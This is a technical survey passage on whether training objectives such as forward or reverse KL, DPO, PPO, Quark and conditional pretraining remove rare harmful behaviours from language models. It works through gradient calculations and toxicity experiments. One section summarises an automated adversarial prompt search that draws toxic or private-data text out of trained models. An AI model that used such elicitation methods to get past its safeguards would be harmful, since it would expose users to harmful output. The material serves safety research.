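At the same temperature, offline reward-weighted training and KL-regularised reinforcement learning have the same target. If they produce different models, either training was too limited to reach the target or the network could not represent it. Tajwar and colleagues studied limited training by comparing one gradient descent step on each divergence.

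### One step of gradient descent

Their analysis gives every response its own logit $f(y)$, a number that training can change without touching the others. The model's probability $p(y)$ is proportional to $\exp f(y)$, and $q(y)$ is the target. Lemma 6.4 gives the change in each logit after one step of size $\eta$:

$$\text{forward KL:} \quad \Delta f(y) = \eta \, \big[ q(y) - p(y) \big]$$

$$\text{reverse KL:} \quad \Delta f(y) = \eta \; p(y) \left[ \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \right]$$

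The logits enter the forward KL divergence only through $-\sum_y q(y) f(y) + \log \sum_y \exp f(y)$, so its derivative with respect to $f(y)$ is $p(y) - q(y)$. The reverse KL derivative has an extra factor of $p(y)$ because reverse KL averages over the model's own distribution $p$.

In the three-response example with weights of $\exp(r)$, the first step looks like this:

| Response | Start | Target | Logit change, forward KL | Logit change, reverse KL |
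|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80.7% | +0.207$\eta$ | +0.264$\eta$ |
| B | 39% | 19.3% | −0.197$\eta$ | −0.218$\eta$ |
| C (harmful) | 1% | 0.009% | −0.010$\eta$ | −0.046$\eta$ |

At the start of training, with $\beta = 1$, the bracketed term in the reverse KL formula is the response's reward minus the average reward. C's reward is −3 and the average is 1.56, so its logit changes by 0.01 × −4.56. At this point, reverse KL lowers C's logit about 4.6 times as fast as forward KL does.

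That ratio overstates the difference in how much C's probability falls, because C's probability also falls whenever A's logit rises. With both effects included, the log-probability of C falls by about 0.057$\eta$ under forward KL and 0.118$\eta$ under reverse KL, a ratio of about two.

The comparison also assumes that both methods use the same learning rate on the divergence itself. The weighted likelihood loss is the forward divergence multiplied by the average weight, which is 5.49 in this example. With raw $\exp(r)$ weights, the first offline step would therefore change C's logit by −0.054$\eta$, slightly more than the reverse KL step. Developers tune the learning rate for each method anyway, as Tajwar and colleagues did. But changing the learning rate scales every logit's change in a step by the same factor, so forward KL still changes C's logit by about a twentieth as much as A's, and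 reverse KL by about a sixth as much.

Both steps shrink as a response becomes rare, the reverse step because it is multiplied by $p(y)$ and the forward step because $q(y) - p(y)$ can never be lower than $-p(y)$. When a response's probability is far above its target, the reverse step is larger by a factor of roughly $\log(p/q) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. This factor depends on how far the probability is above the target, not on how rare the response is.

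If we follow the formulas over many steps with $\eta = 1$, A and B settle close to their targets within about 20 steps under either divergence. By then C has fallen only to about 0.65% under forward KL and 0.4% under reverse KL, and after that it falls mainly through its own small updates. We roughly calculate that C takes about 600 steps to reach 0.1% under forward KL and about 200 under reverse KL. If C had started at one in a million with the same reward, it would be at about 0.8 in a million once A and B had settled, and the next eightfold reduction would take about 6 million steps under forward KL and 2 million under reverse KL. A developer who stopped after a few thousand steps would see almost no difference.

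This calculation uses exact averages over all responses and gives each response a separate logit. Real training uses samples, which may not contain C, and a language model shares parameters across responses, so lowering the probability of a similar response can also lower that of C. The formulas also describe plain gradient descent, while the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. The step counts therefore don't predict how long a real training run would take, but they do show that reverse KL isn't especially good at removing rare responses.

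### The three parts of Theorem 6.5

Tajwar and colleagues then compare pairs of responses. For responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $\Delta(y_1, y_2)$ be the change in $\log \big( p(y_1)/p(y_2) \big)$ after one step. The theorem holds for suitable positive constants $m$, $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$, $c_0 > 1$ and $c_1 < 1$. (The paper writes $\beta$ for $m$, which has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

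1. If $\delta_1 \leq p(y_1) = p(y_2) \leq 1 - \delta_2$ and $q(y_1) \geq q(y_2) + m$, then $\Delta$ is larger under reverse KL. Reverse KL separates two equally probable responses faster when their targets differ.
2. If $p(y_2) + m \leq p(y_1) \leq 1 - \delta_2$ and $q(y_1) = q(y_2) > c_0 \, p(y_1)$, then $\Delta$ is again larger under reverse KL. When two responses are both below a shared target, reverse KL favours the one that is already more probable.
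3. If $p(y_2) + m \leq p(y_1) \leq 1 - \delta_2$ and $q(y_1) = q(y_2) < c_1 \, p(y_2)$, then $\Delta$ is smaller under reverse KL. When two responses are both far above a shared target, reverse KL cuts the more probable one harder relative to the other.

The word "suitable" in part 1 is a real restriction, because the proof needs $p(y_1)$ to exceed a value between the two targets. Suppose a harmful and a harmless response each have a probability of 1%, and the harmful one's target is 0.009%. Reverse KL separates them faster if the harmless one's target is 1% (0.047$\eta$, against 0.010$\eta$ for forward KL), but forward KL is faster if that target is 10% (0.100$\eta$, against 0.070$\eta$ for reverse KL).

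Forward KL is therefore faster when the model rarely produces the response it should give, as on a prompt that triggers harmful behaviour. On the unusual prompt from the previous section, the reference model gives a harmful response 90% of the time and a refusal 10% of the time. One step raises the refusal's logit by 0.84$\eta$ under forward KL and 0.45$\eta$ under reverse KL. If the refusal had a probability of only 1%, the increases would be 0.59$\eta$ and 0.05$\eta$. Reverse KL is slow here because it multiplies the refusal's large advantage by its small probability. Forward KL stays faster only if the offline dataset contains enough refusals.

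Part 3 is the closest to the suspicion about rare harms. Tajwar and colleagues summarise it as reverse KL aggressively reducing probability on "less-likely categories in the target distribution". Those are responses that are unlikely under the target distribution, which is different from responses that the model rarely gives. A rare harmful habit would be $y_2$ in part 3, the response whose probability reverse KL reduces less.

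In a simple example, two harmful responses have probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, both have a target of 0.01%, and one harmless response makes up the rest. Forward KL lowers the common response's logit by 0.100$\eta$ and the rare one's by 0.0009$\eta$. Reverse KL lowers them by 0.631$\eta$ and 0.0017$\eta$, so it is about six times as fast as forward KL on the common response but only about twice as fast on the rare one. The theorem supports the view that on-policy training removes frequent bad behaviour quickly, but it does not guarantee this for the rarest behaviour.

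### What the experiments measured

The experiments began with a bandit problem, in which the learner chooses an action and immediately receives a known reward. Each response was a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward was the average of its tokens' rewards. The reference policy put most of its probability around token 15. One reward function peaked at token 70, which had a reference probability of about 0.2% to 0.3% at each position by the paper's formula. The other peaked at token 20, close to the tokens the reference policy already favoured. The policy was a small transformer with 0.9 million parameters.

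Tajwar and colleagues varied how often on-policy best-of-N drew new samples while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Sampling more often led to faster learning and higher reward, but the benefit was much smaller when the reward peaked near token 20.

They then compared offline methods on fixed data. IPO, which has a negative gradient, found a better policy than best-of-N or RWR, though the gap was smaller for the nearby peak. Adding a term to best-of-N that lowered the probability of rejected responses closed the gap to IPO. That term could diverge to minus infinity, so they applied it only to responses whose probability was above a threshold. This is a sensible way to keep training stable, but it removed the negative gradient from responses that had already become rare.

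The next three language-model tasks used response length as a stand-in for quality. Min Length rewarded the shortest responses. Mode Length rewarded responses close to the dataset's average length of 203, which the reference model already tended to produce. Skew Length also rewarded short responses, but 95% of its preference data consisted of responses cut to a short random length, so the data no longer resembled the reference model's output. Fresher samples helped PPO most on Skew Length, less on Min Length and little on Mode Length. DPO clearly beat supervised training on preferred responses on Min Length and Skew Length, while all the methods performed about equally on Mode Length.

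The paper reports the final results of several methods on the harder tasks. Higher is better for the bandit and lower for length, and the numbers in brackets show the variation.

| Method | Bandit reward, peak at token 70 | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| PPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
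| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

On-policy sampling explains only part of the pattern. On Min Length, offline DPO reached a length of 1, while PPO averaged 20.5 and varied widely. On-policy RWR, which has fresh samples but no negative gradient, did worst. Combining on-policy sampling with a negative gradient gave the best results. On-policy DPO was also much faster than PPO, taking 0.4 hours on Min Length compared with 4.84.

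PPO did about as well with eight gradient steps per sample as with one. Best-of-N improved when the number of steps went from one to two, but reusing samples too much hurt it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's filter on stale responses. Best-of-N has no such filter, so its likelihood loss pulls the model back towards the older model that generated the samples.

The last experiments used ordinary preference data. For AlpacaFarm, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model, treated as ground truth, labelled them. RWR and REINFORCE both achieved higher reward when trained on more recent samples. DPO improved on the reference model more than supervised training on preferred responses did, both on AlpacaFarm and with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback.

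DPO caused likelihood displacement in Pythia on AlpacaFarm. It lowered the probability of both the preferred and the dispreferred responses, and the freed probability went to responses outside the dataset. With Mistral on UltraFeedback, DPO raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the dispreferred ones. Tajwar and colleagues think the results differed because of the larger model and the greater contrast between paired responses. They warn that the responses that gain probability might be good or bad.

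Their Lemma 6.2, on the negative gradient, is weaker evidence than the experiments. It proves that for any model there is some set of preferred and dispreferred responses for which training with a negative gradient widens the gap between them at least as much as training without one. The pairs in an actual dataset may not have this property, and the lemma doesn't cover a harmful response that appears in no pair.

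These experiments measured reward, length, likelihoods and KL divergence, but none measured harmful output. Average reward is a poor way to detect rare harm. In the three-response example, removing C and dividing its probability between A and B in proportion to their current probabilities would raise the average reward only from 1.56 to about 1.61.

The tasks also differ from the safety problem in a more basic way, because in the bandit with the distant peak, and in Min Length and Skew Length, the rare responses were the good ones and training had to make them common. A chatbot with a rare harmful behaviour already gives acceptable answers nearly all the time. Mode Length is the closest analogue. The choice of method made little difference there, but the measurements could not have detected a change in one response in a thousand.

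### Does the direction of the divergence explain mode-seeking?

Theorem 6.5 describes a temporary difference between two methods that eventually reach the same result. Many papers make the stronger claim that reverse KL itself causes reinforcement learning to concentrate on a few outputs. If that were right, the choice between forward and reverse KL might also determine whether a harmful mode survives.

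*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* tests the claim by fitting two kinds of model to a two-peaked target. A single bell curve shows the textbook contrast between the two divergences, but a flexible distribution over categories recovers both peaks under either one. In another simulation, two good responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the better one was less probable under the reference policy. The formula for the optimum predicted that the preference would switch at a temperature of $\beta \approx 0.132$, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. The direction of the divergence stayed the same throughout, so the change in temperature alone caused the switch.

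The paper's remedy for collapse adjusts the rewards so that every response scoring above a threshold has the same probability in the target distribution. This protects rare good responses, and it worked with both KL directions. But it would also protect a rare harmful response that the reward model mistakenly scored above the threshold.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward already creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only resists it. The proposed fix divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which without a KL penalty leads to probabilities proportional to reward. This suppresses bad outcomes less than the usual exponential formula does. An outcome with a tenth of the best outcome's reward would end up a tenth as probable.

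KL direction matters more when the model has limited capacity. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers a checker that marks each output as valid or invalid. As $\beta$ shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference model with its invalid outputs removed and the relative probabilities of its valid outputs unchanged. A model that could represent this target exactly would therefore keep the reference model's diversity among valid outputs. Dymetman argues that a network unable to represent it concentrates on a few valid outputs, and on fewer as $\beta$ decreases.

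His small example has five possible outputs, three of them valid. One policy keeps the valid outputs in the right proportions but produces an invalid one 7% of the time. Another produces invalid outputs only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single valid output. His figures imply that the concentrated policy scores higher on the usual KL-regularised objective when $\beta$ is below about 0.064. The forward KL from the filtered model is 0.07 for the diverse policy and 0.91 for the concentrated one, so minimising it strongly favours the diverse policy.

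This is the best theoretical case for the original suspicion. If these two policies were the only options, mode-covering training would select the more diverse one, which produces more than three times as many invalid outputs. This result depends on a small $\beta$, a model that can't match the target, and a checker that recognises the bad outputs. At $\beta = 0.1$, the reverse KL objective would also select the policy with more invalid outputs.

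*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) defends the conventional explanation that GRPO collapses because it implicitly minimises reverse KL. The paper adds a term intended to approximate forward KL. Within each group of sampled answers, this term pulls the model's relative probabilities towards a target based on reward. On a text benchmark of hard optimisation problems, the new method scored 43.9% for solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, the new method scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%.

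The improvement may be real without supporting their explanation. In their derivation, GRPO has no entropy bonus, so they let the temperature go to zero, and the target becomes a single point on the highest-reward answer. A flexible model trained with forward KL on that target would also collapse. Their added term uses a non-zero temperature, which spreads its target over the whole group. It also measures distance from the target by squared error, which they chose for stability, instead of forward KL. The experiment therefore changed both the target and the distance measure, and either change could have preserved diversity.

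Replacing PPO's reverse KL penalty with a forward one would not isolate the effect of KL direction either, because it also changes the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proves that maximising reward with a forward KL penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. An ablation of KL direction needs to hold the target fixed and change only how the model approaches it.

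*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. Its method, DAR, samples from the current model and trains on the samples by weighted likelihood, with only positive weights. Each round minimises a forward KL divergence to a target that combines the reference model, the current model and the reward. The paper compares DAR with two reinforcement learning methods that use the same pair of KL penalties, which it calls "forward" although they are reverse KL in the usual convention. On summarisation and helpfulness tasks, DAR reached higher final reward and trained more steadily. Reward collapsed in one of the reinforcement learning methods, and the other, a version of PPO, varied much more between runs.

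This is evidence against the idea that reverse KL is what makes on-policy training effective. It isn't a perfectly clean test, because DAR clips large weights and the PPO version relies on a separate network to predict rewards. The result also doesn't show that DAR covers every mode of the original model, since its target moves each round:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\alpha} \, \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 - \alpha} \, e^{A(x, y)/\beta}$$

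Here $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $\pi_t$ the current model and $A$ the reward relative to the average. If every round fitted its target exactly and the relative rewards stayed fixed, the process would settle at $\pi_0 \exp(A/(\alpha\beta))$, up to normalisation. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, values that appear in the ablations, the effective temperature $\alpha\beta$ is 0.005, so a response that scores well below the others would have almost no probability.

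He et al. also trained Qwen2-7B on a harmlessness dataset and asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare each trained model's answers with the reference model's. DAR won 85.8% of the comparisons, GRPO 85.5%, PPO 82.9% and offline DPO 77.9%. The on-policy methods beat the offline one, but DAR, which uses forward KL, did at least as well as the reverse KL methods. The test set had only 1,000 examples, too few to catch a very rare harmful behaviour.

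## Toxicity experiments that compare weighting schemes

Tajwar and colleagues measured reward and likelihood, but not how often a model produced harmful text. Two earlier papers did measure this, mainly for toxic language. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of weighting a fixed body of text. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) compared supervised training on a model's own samples with PPO. Both used versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, so the comparisons between methods matter more today than the exact figures.

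### Six objectives on the same text

Korbak and colleagues applied feedback during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They trained networks with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. No reference model exists at this stage, but the lemma about weighted likelihood training still applies if the distribution of the training text replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

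They studied three kinds of undesirable text:

- **Toxic language.** A classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic, and the reward $R$ was minus that probability.
- **Personal information**, such as email addresses and phone numbers. The reward was minus the number of detected items per character.
- **Python code that breaks PEP8**, the language's style guide. The reward was minus the number of violations per character.

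The baseline was ordinary maximum likelihood training, which gives every sentence a weight of 1. The table shows what one segment $x^i$ (a sentence or a line of code) adds to each of the other five objectives, which training maximises.

| Objective | Contribution of segment $x^i$ |
|---|---|
| Filtering | $\log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ if the document's average reward exceeds $t$, otherwise 0 |
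| Conditional training | $\log \pi_\theta(c^i, x^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i})$, where $c^i$ is a "good" or "bad" label |
| Unlikelihood | $\log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ if $R(x^i) > t$, otherwise $\alpha \sum_j \log(1 - p_j)$ |
| Reward-weighted regression (RWR) | $\exp(R(x^i)/\beta) \, \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ |
| Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) | the same, with $R(x^i) - V$ in place of $R(x^i)$ |

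Here $t$ is a threshold, $p_j$ is the model's probability for the $j$-th token of the segment, and $V$ is the reward the model predicts at that point in the text. AWR trains the model to make this prediction alongside its main task.

Unlikelihood is the only one of the five with a negative gradient. The gradient of $\log(1 - p)$ is $-\frac{p}{1-p} \nabla \log p$, so the push against a token weakens as the token becomes less likely, and almost vanishes when the token is already very unlikely. The factor $\frac{p}{1-p}$ is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.001 at $p = 0.001$. The term therefore can't diverge as a token's probability approaches zero, unlike the penalty that Tajwar and colleagues had to switch off below a threshold.

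Filtering resembles the absolute filter that removed response C in the three-response example, except that it keeps or discards whole documents. In the toxicity task, it discarded documents with an average score above about 0.0008. A sentence with a score of 0.9 could remain only in a document with more than 1,100 other sentences that all scored zero, but a mildly toxic sentence with a score of 0.05 needed only about 65. Korbak acknowledges in his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), that filtering by document makes the comparison with conditional training uneven, because conditional training applies its threshold at a finer level.

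### How much bad text the models produced

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt and scored them with the same tools that had supplied the rewards. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. Conditional training did best on toxicity and personal information. Filtering came second on both and first on code style. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxic language but made little difference to personal information or code style. RWR and AWR did only slightly better than ordinary training.

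An average toxicity score of 0.0141 could come from 1.4% of samples scoring 1 and the rest scoring 0, or from every sample having a low score. The paper therefore also estimates the expected highest score among 25 samples, which depends more on rare outputs than the average does. This measure also fell about tenfold, and conditional training again reduced it the most.

Both measures can miss a harmful behaviour that remains in the model if it starts with an improbable token. This is because the samples came from nucleus sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step, here those outside the top 90% of probability. Lu and colleagues used the same cut-off.

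### Why reward weighting did so little

The poor results of RWR may be due to its settings, so they are weak evidence that positive weights can't suppress bad text. In the toxicity task the reward lies between −1 and 0, and RWR used $\beta = 1$. A sentence with a classifier toxicity probability of 1 therefore keeps a weight of $\exp(-1)$, or 37% of the weight of a clean one. Even a model that fit the weighted distribution perfectly would make such a sentence only about 2.7 times rarer in a given context.

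For personal information the weights were even closer to uniform, because RWR used $\beta = 10$ and the rewards are tiny. By the paper's formula, a 100-character sentence with one email address has a reward of −0.01 and a weight of 0.999, so RWR was almost the same as ordinary training. Korbak and colleagues tuned $\beta$, so either they didn't try smaller values or those values gave a worse balance between reducing bad text and preserving general ability.

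Another problem is that, for toxicity, RWR and AWR used batches 16 times as large as the other methods did, so they made a sixteenth as many updates on the same number of training tokens. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the RWR model averaged 58.2, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model and 53.4 for a network with random initial weights. The RWR model from the personal information task, which used the same batch size as the other methods, averaged 70.1. The RWR model trained for the toxicity task probably suffered from too little training as well as weak weighting.

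The results fit the lemma, which predicts that weak weights have little effect. They don't show what RWR would do with a small $\beta$ and enough updates.

### Prompts chosen to trigger bad text

Korbak and colleagues next tested for behaviour that depends on unusual prompts. They used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat-style model, to write prompts likely to draw out bad text. They scored each prompt by the average score of 512 responses to it, then gave InstructGPT some of the prompts as examples for the next round, favouring those that had worked best. Each search had ten rounds, and they ran the search ten times.

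Conditional training and filtering held up best overall. On toxicity and personal information, conditional training was still up to ten times better than ordinary training after the last round. But every method's scores kept rising each round, with no clear plateau.

The average toxicity score of responses to each model's worst prompt was 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood. Unlikelihood also did best on a fixed set of difficult prompts. But the unlikelihood model had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so its robustness may partly reflect general damage to the model. On personal information, unlikelihood was the least robust method.

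On the other two tasks, the conditional model did worse than the ordinary model on the single worst prompt. For personal information, the best attack scored 0.058 on the conditional model and 0.036 on the ordinary one. For code style, the scores were 0.71 and 0.41. These are individual prompts, and the code scores include violations in the prompt itself, so they don't outweigh the average results. They suggest that a method can make bad text much rarer on average and still leave an unusual prompt that triggers it.

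### Learning the bad text under a label

Conditional training is an odd case for a theory about which modes survive, because it keeps the bad mode on purpose. Every sentence has full weight, including the toxic ones, and the model learns what text looks like after each label:

$$\pi_\theta(x) = \pi_\theta(\text{good}) \, \pi_\theta(x \mid \text{good}) + \pi_\theta(\text{bad}) \, \pi_\theta(x \mid \text{bad})$$

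If training fully succeeds, the sum of the components reproduces the unfiltered text. When using the model, the developer puts the "good" label first and, in the toxicity and personal information tasks, sets the probability of both labels to zero during generation. Users then see only the first component, whose target contains no sentence below the threshold. For users, the method works like a filter on individual sentences, although the network still learns from all the text.

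This is probably why conditional training reduced ability so little. On LAMBADA it did slightly better than ordinary training, and its GLUE average in the toxicity task was 71.4. But a low toxicity score under the "good" label doesn't show that the bad mode is gone, because the model still stores it under the other label. Safety depends on how well the "good" label keeps the model out of the bad mode when a prompt favours it. That separation is imperfect, since the worst prompt in the toxicity task still scored 0.16.

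The separation was also weaker when the labels came late. Korbak and colleagues switched models from ordinary training to training with feedback partway through. On personal information, where a lower score is better, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013. Fine-tuning scored 0.0018 with the last 1.6 billion tokens and 0.0023 with the last 300 million. (The paper prints 3.3 billion instead of 300 million, which conflicts with its own description of the set-up.) After one round of adversarial prompting, a fine-tuned model scored as badly as the model with labels from the start did after ten.

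The fine-tuning results are more relevant because preference training normally starts from a model that has already learned the bad text. The paper reports no on-policy results for comparison. It omits its experiments on reinforcement learning with a KL penalty because the method wasn't competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

### Quark and repeated sampling

Lu and colleagues combined labels with fresh samples. Their method, Quark, repeats three steps. The current model writes responses to the training prompts, which go into a growing pool. A sorting step ranks the whole pool by reward and splits it into $K$ equal groups, each with its own reward token $r_k$. Then the model trains on all the groups, with the matching token in front of the prompt:

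$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{k} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}^k} \Big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k) \big) \Big]$$

The token for the best group comes first both when the model generates new samples and when people later use it. Because the ranking covers the whole pool, a toxic response doesn't get the top token merely for being the best of several bad answers to one prompt, whereas best-of-N could select it for that reason.

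The first term of Quark's objective is likelihood training with equal weights. The penalty puts the reference model first, so it is a forward KL divergence. The objective has no negative gradient or reverse KL divergence. If mode-covering objectives like this one necessarily preserved harmful behaviours, Quark should do much worse than PPO.

The toxicity test used GPT-2 large, with 85,000 training prompts and 10,000 non-toxic test prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to lead to toxic text. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, provided both the reward and the final scores. The model wrote 25 continuations for each test prompt, and the main measure was the chance that at least one was toxic. The second column below shows results on creative-writing prompts, which were not used in training. DAPT is a supervised baseline that continues ordinary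 training on non-toxic web text.

| Model | At least one toxic in 25, RealToxicityPrompts | At least one toxic in 25, WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% |

If all test prompts were equally risky, the first column would mean that about 2.9% of GPT-2's responses were toxic, compared with 1.8% of DAPT's, 0.18% of PPO's and 0.14% of Quark's. The true averages are higher because some prompts are riskier than others. PPO and Quark, which both sampled from the model, cut the rate more than tenfold, while DAPT, which trained on clean text from elsewhere, reduced it relatively little.

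Quark's lead over PPO is small, and the paper reports no error bars. Human raters compared the two on 100 RealToxicityPrompts prompts and judged each less toxic equally often. The safer conclusion is that Quark matched PPO rather than beat it.

An ablation on validation prompts comes close to testing the suspicion about offline training, because it changes where the samples come from but keeps the same loss.

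| Source of new samples | Training data | At least one toxic in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Current model with the top token | all groups, with tokens | 3.5% |
| Initial model | all groups, with tokens | 18.3% |
| Current model, no tokens | best group only | 14.6% |
| Current model with the top token | best group only | 1.4% |

With samples from the initial model only, toxic continuations were about five times as common by this measure. The large advantage of on-policy data can't come from switching to reverse KL, since both versions used the same loss. Fresh samples changed the target, because the best fifth of the pool became cleaner as cleaner text was added. Repeated reward weighting similarly sharpens its target every round.

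On-policy data wasn't enough either. The third version also sampled from the current model, but it kept only the best group and used no tokens, and it did nearly as badly as the offline version. The fourth version had the lowest toxicity, but the diversity of its word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43 and its text became much less fluent.

The results for the last two versions are hard to reconcile, because a token that appears on all the training data conveys no information and so shouldn't make a tenfold difference. The runs weren't repeated, so single rows in this table may be unreliable.

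Quark also retains toxic behaviour that its low-reward tokens can elicit. At every stage of training, lower-reward tokens still produced more toxic text than higher-reward ones, although the output for all tokens became less toxic over time. Lu and colleagues suggest erasing the low-reward tokens before a public release, but warn that this doesn't fully solve the problem. Erasing a token leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and anyone with the weights could presumably train a replacement.

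In a separate experiment on repetitive text, repeated word pairs made up 40% of the output with Quark, 24% with unlikelihood training and 19% with the two combined. This suggests that adding a negative gradient to Quark helps, which fits the finding by Tajwar and colleagues that fresh samples and negative gradients work best together.

### Later tests of weighting, filtering and labels

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the DAR method from the previous section, compared DAR with supervised training on only the best of several responses from the current model. In GPT-4-Turbo's harmlessness comparisons with the reference model, best-response training won 84.4% of the time and DAR won 85.8%. Five other on-policy methods won between 82.2% and 84.9%, so the choice of method made little difference when the training responses came from the current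 model.

Offline DPO scored 77.9%, but the gap between it and the on-policy methods has several possible causes. The on-policy methods learned from an AI annotator's feedback. Their answers were also much shorter, at about 30 to 50 characters compared with 115 for offline DPO, so many may have been brief refusals. There was also no offline weighted likelihood run for comparison.

The idea of labelling bad text has returned in larger models. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe passages, covering about 5% of positions. At use, a search procedure repeatedly drops the half of the candidate continuations that make the tag most likely to come next. Every model then had instruction training that included refusals, after which nearly all harmful requests failed. Differences appeared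 only after further training on school maths problems, which weakened the refusals:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| All of these, plus warning tags | about 8% |

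When the tags were added only at the instruction stage, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. This agrees with the earlier finding that labels work less well when they are added late, and the model here is about 14 times as large.

Filtering did much worse here than in the GPT-2 experiments, but the two tests measured different behaviour. Korbak and colleagues mostly measured what a model wrote unprompted, and filtering removes bad text that the model could otherwise imitate. Maini and colleagues measured answers to harmful requests, and they suspect that a model trained without unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the filtered model also learned from a narrower range of text, which may have contributed to the result.

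*Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that the effect of filtering training data also depends on the kind of harm. Filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that lacked knowledge of them, and this knowledge was hard to restore later. According to the paper, filtering seems to offer no durable protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. Its proposed explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, which can be removed, while a tone or a willingness to comply has many sources.

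*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) rewrites toxic passages instead of discarding them. It uses a language model to remove the toxicity while preserving the meaning, then trains on the cleaned text. This offline supervised training alone lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.18. The reduction is substantial, but the figures aren't directly comparable with Quark's because the starting models differ.

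Researchers still disagree about whether a model should ever learn to produce harmful text, even under a label. *Two to Tango* (2026) argues that harmful responses should never be positive targets for safety training, and that if they enter the objective at all, their gradient should push the model away from them. The paper argues this on design grounds without testing labelled data, and the results with tags are evidence against it.

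Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether a model can be trained on too little toxic text. They trained one-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They then applied either supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data or DPO on UltraFeedback. The scores below are average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, from 0 to 100.

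| Share of 4chan in pretraining | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.2 | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 10% | 46.1 | 25.8 | 13.0 |

With clean pretraining data, neither method made much difference. With 10% toxic data, the starting model was more toxic, but both methods left it less toxic than its clean counterpart, DPO by a wide margin. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so later training can change it without disturbing much else. If so, a behaviour could be hard to remove because it was rare in pretraining, whichever divergence the later training minimises. The two methods used different data as well as different losses, so DPO's negative gradient may not be the only reason for its larger effect.

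## Direct preference optimization against reinforcement learning on safety data

DPO is an offline method, but unlike supervised training on preferred responses, it has a term that lowers the probability of rejected ones. If rare harms survive supervised training because it lacks this term, DPO should remove them about as well as PPO does. In theory, DPO can remove only harmful responses that appear in its preference pairs or resemble those that do. On the one safety dataset where researchers have compared the two methods in detail, DPO left far more unsafe responses than PPO.

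### What a DPO step does to a rare response

Suppose again that every response has its own logit. One DPO step of size $\eta$ on a pair then changes only two logits:

$$\Delta f(y_w) = +s, \qquad \Delta f(y_l) = -s, \qquad s = \eta \beta \, \sigma\big( -\beta \, [\, h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) \,] \big)$$

The size of DPO's update on a pair depends on how far the model has already separated the two responses, regardless of how probable the dispreferred one is. So when a rare response appears as the dispreferred one, DPO pushes it down as hard as it would a common one.

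How often a harmful response appears in the pairs still matters. In the three-response example from earlier sections, the reference model gives probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1% to A, B and the harmful response C. If the pairs come from the reference model and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average first step at $\beta = 1$ raises A's logit by 0.114$\eta$ and lowers C's by 0.0097$\eta$, about a twelfth as much. The ratio was a twentieth for forward KL and a sixth for reverse KL, so DPO starts between the two.

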